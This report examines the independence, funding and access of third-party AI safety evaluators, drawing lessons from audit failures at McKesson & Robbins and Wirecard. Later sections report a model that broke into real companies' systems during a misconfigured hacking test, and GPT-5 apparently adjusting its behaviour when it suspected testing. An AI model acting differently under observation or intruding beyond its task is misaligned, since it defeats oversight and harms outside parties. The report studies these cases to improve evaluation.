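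- It publishes which tests it ran, with which settings and tools, and which version of the model it had.
- Developers see the report before publication and can ask for the removal of confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it is unflattering. SecureBio also withholds dangerous biological details itself. When it redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect the conclusions.

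This last practice is valuable because readers can't judge the importance of a passage they haven't seen. METR made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

SecureBio adds safeguards that AEF-1 doesn't require. It keeps a set of test questions that no outsider sees, and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the questions it shares. A model that does much better on the shared questions may have seen them in training. SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, so they can't train a model to pass particular questions.

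In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum set stricter terms for evaluators who work inside a developer. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has signatories including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff of several evaluators. It says that AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. The company should be able to request redactions only for a limited time before publication, and only to protect a few interests, such as privacy, security and intellectual property. It also says that evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.

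Accenture could have trouble meeting the condition on other business, because it makes money by helping companies and governments deploy AI. If a large part of that business involves Anthropic's models, the partnership would fail the Forum's condition but arguably meet Anthropic's. A firm that sells a product to its own clients has a reason to want the product to look safe, even if the developer pays it little for the evaluation.

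### Recent jobs, job offers and competitors' stakes

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes about science and technology, thinks these rules make the evaluators look more independent than they are. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the financial and career ties between the Forum's members and AI companies. People involved with the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, which he criticised in a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, on 3 December 2026.

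His most concrete objection is that the employment question on the AEF-1 checklist covers only jobs that members of the evaluation team hold with the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who starts there next month, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

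Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- Someone who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, then received credit in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and appears as a contributor on the system card for GPT-4o, one of its models. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o.

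METR disclosed the job talks in the first example, even though the checklist question did not require it to. Bak-Coleman's source for them is the disclosures section of METR's own assessment. But the example does show that disclosure may not be enough. Someone negotiating a salary with a company has an obvious reason not to annoy it, and a reader who learns of the talks can't tell which findings, if any, that person softened. Taking that person off the assessment would have been a better remedy.

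Disclosures were missing in Cunningham's and Hewitt's cases, and their earlier ties were public only because they or OpenAI had published them elsewhere. Both ties would probably fall within the 48 months that *PNAS* uses. Neither case is evidence that the evaluation was wrong. Hewitt's consulting was on persuasion, not mental health, and a former OpenAI employee may be harder on the company than an outsider. But readers could consider those possibilities only if they knew about the earlier work.

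AEF-1 has a general rule that evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, which arguably already covers a recent job or a pending offer. Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific question would reveal them. Specific questions matter because a general rule leaves evaluators to decide whether a tie could bias them. In the valuation experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, people badly underestimated how much their role had affected their judgement.

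The next objection is that AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar the developer's competitors from doing so. OpenAI could in theory control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and AEF-1 would require disclosure only of any equity that OpenAI held. By comparison, the two main US heart associations treat a tie to a competing drug's maker as a relevant conflict. Members of their guideline panels who have such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

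Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. The companies' announcements confirm both facts, but, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges, they don't show that Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds it, the likely bias is against OpenAI, because an investor in Anthropic's position would gain from a harsh report. In most audit scandals, the bias favors the company being audited.

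The Forum's September letter already partly answers this objection. Its condition on ownership refers to "frontier AI companies" in general, so an embedded evaluator that a rival owned or governed would not meet it. The letter doesn't mention minority stakes, and Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is presumably a minority one.

Members' own policies also go further than the checklist. METR asks its staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. That test has no time limit or list of approved relationships, so it covers discussions about jobs, old employers and friendships. SecureBio has a conflict-of-interest policy and discloses potential conflicts besides funding. These policies address part of the criticism of the members but not the criticism of AEF-1, because another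 evaluator could adopt the standard without adopting such policies.

### Donors and effective altruism

Assessors that refuse developers' money need other funders. Much of the money for AI safety research has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a major danger. Bak-Coleman argues that this money doesn't separate evaluators from the industry, because some of the billionaires who fund the charities that support evaluators also invest in AI companies. People also move between AI companies, these charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, was previously an adviser at OpenAI and a programme director at Longview Philanthropy, a funder linked to the movement.

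METR has ties of this kind, though some are old and indirect. It began as part of the Alignment Research Center, to which the funder Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, is married to the Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. METR has disclosed more immediate ties in a statement quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). It says that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it followed the rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

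Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 doesn't cover any of this adequately, because it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and its rules on family are too narrow. In his hypothetical example, a father invests in his children's AI company. His son later starts an evaluation organisation, which the father's charity funds. The son has given his shares in the AI company to his sister, who still works there. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal the father's investment or the sister's shares.

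The donor's stake is the more important gap, because it could affect every assessment an organisation carries out. Even if an evaluator's main donor owned part of Anthropic and never commented on the evaluator's findings, its staff could guess which findings would be unwelcome. Bak-Coleman expects the reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and says he objects to the structure, whatever individuals intend. That reply deserves more weight than he gives it, because a donor who can't profit personally from the shares has less reason to protect their price. However, the charity that holds the shares still has more to spend when the price goes up.

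It's also unclear which way these ties would bias an evaluator. Many effective altruists give money to AI safety because they think AI could kill everyone, so you might expect the evaluators they fund to exaggerate the danger. Bak-Coleman dismisses such warnings as "crank claims". But *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay from inside the AI safety community, argues that evaluations became the community's flagship project and ended up helping the AI companies.

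A shared outlook could also affect what evaluators look for. People who worry mainly about catastrophes may test carefully for biological weapons and give less attention to discrimination or bad medical advice. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group and Forum member, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. The Forum's letter recommends several evaluators with different viewpoints for each developer. This should help if their viewpoints do differ, though evaluators with the same donors would add less variety.

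Bak-Coleman has mapped who is connected to whom, with a good deal of help from AI, and invites corrections. The map can't show whether the connections change what evaluators write. Researchers studied this question for credit ratings by comparing how agencies with different ties rated the same companies. Doing the same for AI would require several evaluators, funded in different ways, to test the same model and publish comparable results.

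### The threat of losing access

Even an evaluator with no financial or personal ties to a developer would want to be invited back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address this incentive, and the problem is probably worse than in accounting. An accounting firm that loses a client has others, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an evaluator that loses access to one of them can no longer do much of the work it exists to do.

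Gyges makes the same point about METR's work at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. A bank can't tell its supervisors to leave, whereas Anthropic can revoke all of METR's authority at any time. METR itself said in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight".

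METR's record is evidence that the threat hasn't silenced it. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument with access to unpublished material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that claim. Anthropic then gave METR more access.

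Anthropic's tolerance of METR's criticism doesn't show that evaluators in general can criticize developers without losing access. Anthropic was advertising its openness to outside evaluators at the time, so cutting off METR would have been embarrassing. A small, little-known evaluator doesn't have that protection. There is also no public record of evaluators who tone down a report to keep their access, or of those a developer never invites because it expects them to be difficult.

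In its letter, the Forum asks for protection against retaliation and mentions lawsuits and funding in particular. It does not mention a right to return, so a developer could meet both specific demands and still choose a different assessor the next year.

### Pooled funding, assigned evaluators and public institutes

Three remedies would weaken the developer's hold over its evaluators, and two of them resemble parts of the Gujarat trial.

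Pooled funding copies the Gujarat trial, in which a central fund, rather than the plants, paid the auditors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because donations have been too small and unpredictable to support the field. No single developer could then punish an evaluator by refusing to pay it. But the proposal would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, convene the founding members and provide the first money. In Gujarat, the researchers and the regulator ran the scheme, and the plants had no say in it. A fund that the developers govern together would not protect an evaluator that the industry as a whole finds too strict.

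Even with pooled funding, a developer could still choose a lenient evaluator. Having a third party assign evaluators would prevent that, and would follow the trial, which assigned auditors at random. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors they have selected. It proposes a clearinghouse to provide accreditation, funding and independence. Such a body would be well placed to assign evaluators to developers. Evaluators would then have less reason to fear losing access, because their next assignment would no longer depend on pleasing the last developer.

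Random assignment, however, needs interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had many small firms that took the same kinds of readings. SecureBio's biologists can't stand in for a team that studies whether models deceive their developers, and developers will be reluctant to open their most sensitive systems to an evaluator they haven't vetted. With so few qualified organisations, a clearinghouse would at first be choosing between two or three candidates for each kind of risk, but the developer would still lose its veto over the choice.

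Public evaluators are the most financially independent assessors, because neither the developers nor donors with shares in them pay for the work. A government can also pass a law that gives its evaluators access, which would put them in the position of the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison. But ministers may want a domestic AI company to succeed, or may not want to upset a foreign one that is about to build data centres. Public institutes also have limited staff and computing power. UK AISI describes work by an international network of such institutes, in which France's institute advised evaluators on what to prioritise when resources are short.

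The Gujarat trial didn't test replacing private evaluators with public ones, because private firms still did the audits. But a public institute could take the role that engineering colleges had in the trial and repeat a random sample of private evaluators' tests without warning. It could also publish how closely the results matched, so that the fund could pay accurate evaluators more. None of the three remedies includes these back-checks or the accuracy bonus, although the trial provides more evidence for them than for central payment or random assignment.

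Back-checks would suit capability tests better than claims about past decisions, such as whether managers at a meeting chose to ignore a warning, because the meeting can't be repeated. An institute with the same model version and questions can rerun a capability test and expect a similar score, much as the colleges could measure the same chimney again.

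## What happens when auditors rely on what the client shows them

An auditor with no ties to its client can still approve false accounts if it sees only what the client chooses to show. In DeAngelo's terms, it is willing to report a breach but doesn't discover it. Two of the best-known failures of this kind happened about 80 years apart, at the American drug company McKesson & Robbins and the German payments company Wirecard. In both cases the auditors looked at plenty of documents, but many were fake.

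### How an auditor tests a record

Suppose a company's ledger lists 10,000 unpaid invoices, and an auditor wants to know whether customers really owe the money. The auditor can't check them all, so it chooses a sample. For each sampled invoice, it looks at the original documents, such as the customer's order and the delivery note. It also writes to the customer to ask how much they owe, and the customer replies directly to the auditor. Accountants call this last step confirmation.

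Choosing the sample prevents the client from hiding bad records behind good ones. If 5% of the invoices are fake and the client picks 60 for the auditor to test, it can pick 60 real ones. If the auditor picks them at random, the chance of missing every fake is roughly:

P(no fakes in the sample) = (1 − share of fakes)^(sample size) = 0.95^60 ≈ 0.05

The auditor would therefore find at least one fake about 95% of the time, provided it can recognise a fake when it sees one.

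It helps auditors to see original documents, because a client can change a date or an amount in a copy and leave awkward details out of a summary. To check physical goods, auditors go to the warehouse and count them, or watch the client's staff count them.

A dishonest manager can print an order, an invoice and a delivery note that agree perfectly. Confirmation, in which the auditor writes to customers directly, deals with this because the manager can't easily control what a real customer tells the auditor. The auditor has to control the whole exchange, including finding the customer's address, or the client can answer the letter itself.

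All of these tests start from the ledger, so they are bad at finding what the company has left out of it. To look for unrecorded debts, an auditor starts from evidence outside the ledger, such as suppliers' statements, and checks whether the debts shown there are also in the ledger. Similarly, an auditor who suspected an AI developer of leaving out a bad test result would get little help from the developer's list of tests, but records of what its computers had run might reveal the missing test.

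### McKesson & Robbins

At the end of 1937, McKesson & Robbins reported assets of more than $87 million, of which about $19 million did not exist. The invented assets were $10 million of inventory, $9 million that customers supposedly owed and $75,000 in cash, according to the SEC's findings, reprinted in its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968). When the fraud came to light in December 1938, the invented assets had grown to about $21 million.

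The company's president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had earlier convictions for commercial fraud. Two of his brothers worked at the company under false names, and a third ran its sham trading partners. On paper, the company bought crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which stored the drugs until an agent sold them abroad. A Montreal banking firm supposedly handled the payments. The suppliers, the agent and the banking firm were all either fictitious or fronts.

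Price, Waterhouse & Co. audited Coster's companies for 14 years. In a confidential letter to its members, the American Institute of Accountants (1939) summarised what the auditors said they had checked. They had compared the inventory sheets with the stock records, and the prices with purchase invoices and trade journals. Company officials had signed certificates for the quantity and condition of the goods. The auditors had tested entries in the crude drug trade's 700 or so customer balances against invoices and shipping notices, then checked later payments against the banking firm's statements. The conspirators had produced the documents so that they would match one another.

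The auditors had not inspected the inventory or written to the customers. They had talked to the president about writing to customers, and the president had asked them not to. The auditors thought it unnecessary, partly because the accounts seemed to be in excellent condition and partly because the sales agent had guaranteed to cover losses of up to $900,000. Even if the agent had been real, that guarantee would have covered only about a tenth of the invented debts.

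Looking for the inventory or asking customers to confirm their debts would probably have exposed the fraud. Until mid-1935, McKesson claimed to keep the nonexistent drugs at its own plant in Bridgeport, Connecticut, where an auditor could have looked for them. The foreign customers were real companies that had never done this kind of business with McKesson, so they would have had no reason to confirm the debts.

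The auditors did ask for one kind of outside confirmation. After 1934, the Canadian suppliers mailed letters directly to the auditors' offices, stating how much of McKesson's inventory they held. Receiving the letters directly was the right procedure, but the letters were forged and Coster's side controlled the suppliers. The SEC concluded that when a company does much of its business through agents the auditor doesn't know, the auditor must establish their reliability by "completely independent methods".

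Price, Waterhouse & Co. argued that nobody could expect an ordinary audit to detect a conspiracy led by a company's president, and that such conspiracies were too rare to justify the cost of looking for them. This and similar comments implied that only a check of every transaction would have worked. The SEC disagreed, because the same staff would have examined more of the same false documents. The auditors had already spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit, about 97% of them on parts of the company without fraud. They needed evidence from a different source, and a few letters could have provided it.

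More than a fifth of the company's assets did not exist. The SEC thought the auditors who missed this had not been vigilant enough, but they had done broadly what the profession then considered mandatory. Many accountants already inspected inventory and wrote to customers, but neither step was compulsory. The profession made both normal procedure after the scandal.

### Wirecard

Wirecard processed electronic payments and belonged to the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. It said that partner companies processed payments on its behalf in countries where it had no licence, mostly in Asia. This business supposedly produced half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profits. Wirecard said a trustee held the resulting cash in bank accounts, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines.

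By June 2020 those accounts supposedly held €1.9 billion. Wirecard then disclosed that the money probably didn't exist and filed for insolvency. In September 2026, the presiding judge in its former chief executive's criminal trial said there was no sign the partner business had ever existed, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*.

EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. For the years 2016 to 2018, it accepted documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself as proof of the money in Singapore. People with first-hand knowledge told the Financial Times that EY did not ask the bank, OCBC, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. An auditor at another firm called confirming bank balances "equivalent to day-one training at audit school". Another person briefed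 on the matter said that Wirecard had no relationship with OCBC and that the trustee had no such account there. If so, a truthful reply from the bank would have exposed the problem.

EY has since said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee. That may explain why it didn't write to OCBC, but it doesn't make the trustee's documents more reliable. Bank secrecy generally protects the customer, who can waive it, so EY could have asked for the trustee's written permission to contact the bank. A refusal would have given EY good reason to doubt the balance. In June 2020, the banks in the Philippines told EY that the accounts did not exist and that paperwork it had seen was "spurious".

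EY had received a warning four years earlier. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that the firm wrote to the trustee, Citadelle, to confirm about €150 million. A Citadelle director replied in writing that the company had held no money for Wirecard or its subsidiaries at the end of 2015. EY asked Wirecard to explain. Wirecard's head of accounting, who denies any part in the fraud, answered that the letter covered only "direct cash" and not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow. Citadelle then confirmed the €150 million.

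So EY received the right answer from outside the company, then asked the company to explain it. It could instead have asked Citadelle for the bank's own statements, or insisted on a reply from OCBC. A former Wirecard executive, the chief prosecution witness, told the court that he had faked later bank statements and confirmations, which Citadelle then sent to EY. Like the letters from Canada, these documents came from a supposedly independent party that was passing on the fraudsters' work.

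A German parliamentary committee of inquiry into Wirecard appointed a team of auditors, led by Martin Wambach, to review 40,000 emails and EY's working papers. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report* describes the team's findings. Wambach concluded that in its 2014 to 2016 audits, EY had missed signs of possible fraud and, on key questions, relied on what executives told it. In 2018, Wirecard's data were not detailed enough to check individual payments, and EY seemed to have validated the Asian revenue only indirectly, through balance confirmations from Wirecard's partners and the trustee. Wambach thought EY should have examined the payment systems of two of those partners. After the committee published its report, the lawmaker Cansel Kiziltepe said that EY "could and should have noticed" the fraud (Insurance Journal, 2021).

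On 31 March 2023, Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in the audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000, fined individual auditors up to €300,000 and barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest entities. The firm could appeal. Its fine was about 5% of the nearly €10 million it had earned from auditing Wirecard over a decade.

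EY says that it acted in good faith and that even very thorough audits may not uncover such an elaborate fraud. That is fair in general, but this fraud depended on EY not speaking to the bank. Unlike in the McKesson case, confirmation was already standard practice by 2016. Hansrudi Lenz, an accounting professor, told the Financial Times that guidelines required the auditor to have full control over it, so a better standard would not have helped much if EY didn't follow the existing one.

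### Legal rights to see and ask

Auditors have legal powers as well as professional guidelines. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, a company's auditor has a right of access at all times to its books, accounts and vouchers, whatever form they are in. The auditor may also require directors, employees and anyone who holds the company's books to provide information and explanations. Knowingly or recklessly giving the auditor materially false information in reply is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

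With these rights, the auditor's access depends much less on the client's goodwill. A finance director can't hand over ten files and withhold the rest as confidential. But the rights mostly apply only to the company and its subsidiaries, so they would not force a foreign bank to answer the auditor's letter. To get information from a foreign subsidiary, the auditor has to ask the parent company, which must take all reasonable steps to obtain it.

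In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act prohibits a company's directors and officers, and anyone acting under their direction, from fraudulently influencing, coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor to make the accounts materially misleading. This ban doesn't give the auditor a general right to search the company's files. Refusing to give an opinion until it has seen enough evidence is the auditor's main leverage, because a listed company must file audited accounts.

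In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, replaced its old rules on confirmations with AS 2310, which applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. According to an SEC document from the Federal Register, the auditor should select the items, send the requests and receive the replies. The standard also gives more specific directions on what to do when a confirmation doesn't produce reliable evidence. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of Adoption of New AS 2310* justifies the standard on the grounds that evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence that comes only from the company.

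AS 2310 also requires the auditor to confirm cash that other parties hold, or to get reliable evidence of it by directly accessing information that a knowledgeable outside source maintains. Screenshots that the client emails to the auditor would not be enough.

### When the evidence doesn't arrive

Sometimes an auditor does everything right and still can't get the evidence. This is called a scope limitation, and the international auditing standards set out how the auditor's opinion should reflect it. The auditor first asks whether the possible error is material, meaning large or important enough to affect users' decisions. If it is, the auditor asks whether the error could be pervasive, undermining the accounts as a whole and not just one part of them.

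For example, suppose a company reports total assets of €500 million, and its auditor treats an error above €5 million as material. Some of the company's cash is supposedly in a foreign account, but the bank hasn't answered the auditor's letter. The auditor's opinion depends on how much money is at stake and what it learns next (all amounts are invented):

| What happens next | Opinion | What the auditor tells users |
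|---|---|---|
| The bank lets the auditor look at its own records, which show the full €20 million | Unmodified, or "clean" | The accounts give a fair picture |
| No other evidence turns up, but the balance is €20 million and affects little else | Qualified | The accounts give a fair picture, except for the possible effects of a balance the auditor couldn't verify |
| No other evidence turns up, the balance is €300 million, and customers supposedly paid for half of the year's sales through the account | Disclaimer | The auditor can't give an opinion |
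| The bank finally replies that the €300 million account doesn't exist, and the company refuses to correct its accounts | Adverse | The accounts do not give a fair picture |

An unanswered letter can lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, but it can't justify an adverse opinion by itself. An adverse opinion requires evidence that the accounts are wrong, which the bank's late reply provides in this example.

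The rules are stricter if the client's managers cause the problem, for example by telling the auditor not to contact the bank. The auditor must ask them to lift the restriction and, if they refuse, tell the board and look for the evidence another way. If that fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must resign where that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. When Coster asked his auditors not to write to customers, they agreed and did not mention it in their published opinion. The SEC recommended in its findings that auditors name any generally accepted procedure they omit and explain why.

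In the summer of 2020, EY refused to approve Wirecard's accounts for 2019, having approved those for the years before (Knauth, 2026, *Wirecard-Skandal*). An auditor paid by its client has an obvious reason to put off such a refusal. People who relied on the earlier accounts could not have known that EY had never heard from the Singapore bank. By issuing a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, EY would have told them that evidence was missing, even if nobody yet suspected fraud.

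### What sampling and confirmation can miss

Even a well-run audit can miss serious problems. A random sample of 60 invoices will probably include a fake if 5% are fake, but if only 1% are, the auditor has a 55% chance of missing them all (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55). If there is one fake among 10,000, the auditor will almost certainly miss it. Financial auditors reduce this risk by testing the largest items individually, since a single small invoice rarely matters. That works less well for safety claims, because the one release where a developer skipped a test may look like all the others.

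Forged originals can fool auditors too, because auditors are not experts in authenticating documents and have traditionally accepted a record as genuine unless something gave them reason to doubt it. Confirming records with outsiders reduces this risk, but McKesson's auditors and EY both received false confirmations from outsiders who were fictitious or passed on forged papers. Checking that an outsider exists and has no hidden connection to the client takes more work, and a large enough conspiracy could defeat that check as well.

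Confirmation also requires an outsider who knows the answer. A bank keeps its own record of a customer's balance, but nobody outside an AI developer may know what happened in an internal test or a meeting about a release. An auditor could instead compare records that different people and systems made at the time, such as emails, test logs and computing bills. Falsifying all of them consistently would be harder than writing one misleading summary, but the developer would still control most of the evidence.

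## What AI evaluators are allowed to see

An AI developer holds almost all the evidence about its own models, so it can decide what an outside evaluator sees, for how long, and how much of it the public can later read about.

### The records behind a safety claim

Suppose a developer states that its new model can't give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, and that a filter blocks anyone who asks for it. To check this, an auditor would want:

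- The exact model version behind each result. Developers test many versions during training, and a low score for an early one is weak evidence about the one customers use.
- The weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. With the weights, an evaluator can study the model's internal activity, or train it further to see whether it has knowledge it normally refuses to share.
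- Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out an answer. They can reveal whether a model failed a question because it lacked the knowledge or because it declined to help.
- Training data and logs. Test questions may have leaked into the data, which inflates scores, and the logs record what behaviour the developer rewarded.
- Raw test results, meaning every answer and its score, including those from runs the developer discarded.
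- Incident logs and transcripts of real use, which may show what happened when the filter was down.
- The staff, who can explain the records and may remember things nobody wrote down.

Summaries of these records can contain mistakes that a reader cannot detect. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative. METR also thought the survey was weak evidence about risk because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

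Records can also be incomplete by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking tests in which the company told its model Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a configuration error, the model was connected to the open internet, and it broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent and disclosed three such incidents in July. In August, staff preparing transcripts to share with METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

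Anthropic, not METR, discovered that incident, because Anthropic had to hand over a complete set of records. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Anthropic used Claude itself to review. No outside team could read all 481 million, but an auditor would want to run its own search, or at least check a random sample of the transcripts Claude had passed as harmless.

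### Three levels of access

Evaluators often describe their access as "deep" or "limited", which makes it hard to compare one evaluation with another. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, break it down into access to the model, information about the model, and time. They then propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
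|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some internals, such as how probable the model rated each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator sees all the internals and can train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

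The levels are meant to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3, in that order. This is a little odd, because a developer could truthfully describe the lowest level as best practice.

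Time matters as much as the type of access. Some evaluators get more than 20 working days before a release, while others get none. Two evaluators, UK AISI and Apollo, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, a team can run tests it has already built, but it will struggle to design new ones or to find out whether a surprising score came from the model or from a bug in the test.

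Even with plenty of time, a black-box evaluator can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a usable answer to a dangerous question once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095). If users ask the question a million times after release, the model will give a usable answer about 100 times.

Grey-box access helps because the evaluator can calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer:

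P(answer) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

This works only for wordings that the evaluator thinks to check, and a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways. It also can't reveal knowledge that training has almost completely suppressed. To find that knowledge, the evaluator may need a version of the model without safety training, which black-box access can include, or permission to train the model further.

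The other weakness of black-box testing is that a model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it found signs in the reasoning traces that the model sometimes considered whether it was being tested and adjusted its approach. An evaluator who saw only the final answers would have had no reason to question the model's good behaviour. Reasoning traces help only if the model writes such thoughts down. If it doesn't, an evaluator with white-box access can look for internal activity linked to recognising tests, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour changes. Evaluators can also check transcripts of ordinary use, where the model has less reason to think it is being tested.

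The levels are for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so even AL3 wouldn't tell an evaluator whether a manager had overruled the safety team.

### From written assurances to a risk report

Access can vary widely even for one evaluator, as it has for METR. For the GPT-5 evaluation, OpenAI gave METR some reasoning traces and written answers to a checklist of questions. The answers covered things METR couldn't check from outside, such as whether training had made the model's written reasoning misleading. METR acknowledged that its conclusions relied on these assurances. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

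Financial auditors collect similar statements from managers, called written representations. International auditing standards require them but don't accept them as sufficient evidence on their own. An auditor of GPT-5 would have asked for the training logs as well.

A year later, METR received much more information, but most of it still came from the developer. METR (2026) based its pre-release assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on the company's scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), its answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one staff member. METR also had access to the model, including its reasoning, for ten working days and ran a few tests of its own. An auditor might also have rerun a random sample of the 212 benchmarks. If a tenth of the scores had been wrong, a sample of 20 would have had an almost 90% chance of including at least one wrong score.

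METR drafted its summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. Auditors also show clients their drafts to catch factual errors, but the client can't edit the opinion.

METR's review, published on 20 October 2026, rested on less evidence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal risk report from August. They call the review "relatively lightweight" and say Anthropic engaged them before it announced better access for evaluators. By reading a report closely, experts can spot conclusions that don't follow from the evidence given, but not test results that the company left out.

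Anthropic could also have redacted any part of the review or vetoed all of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. That is reassuring about this review, but the power to veto makes published reviews as a group less trustworthy. Suppose evaluators write 100 reviews, 20 of them find a serious problem, and developers block half of those 20. The public then sees 90 reviews, of which 11% report a serious problem instead of 20%, even if none of the 90 has been altered. Evaluators can point out a redaction in the published review, but a veto may leave them no document in which to disclose it.

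### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and how much employees used AI.

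*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR's team had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models and to the dates when models became available to most employees. These dates matter because a model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, so it would score low on the model-access part of Charnock and colleagues' scale. The internal records were probably more useful than model access for studying the pace of research inside a company.

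METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025. It stressed that this estimate was uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement came from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on its version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

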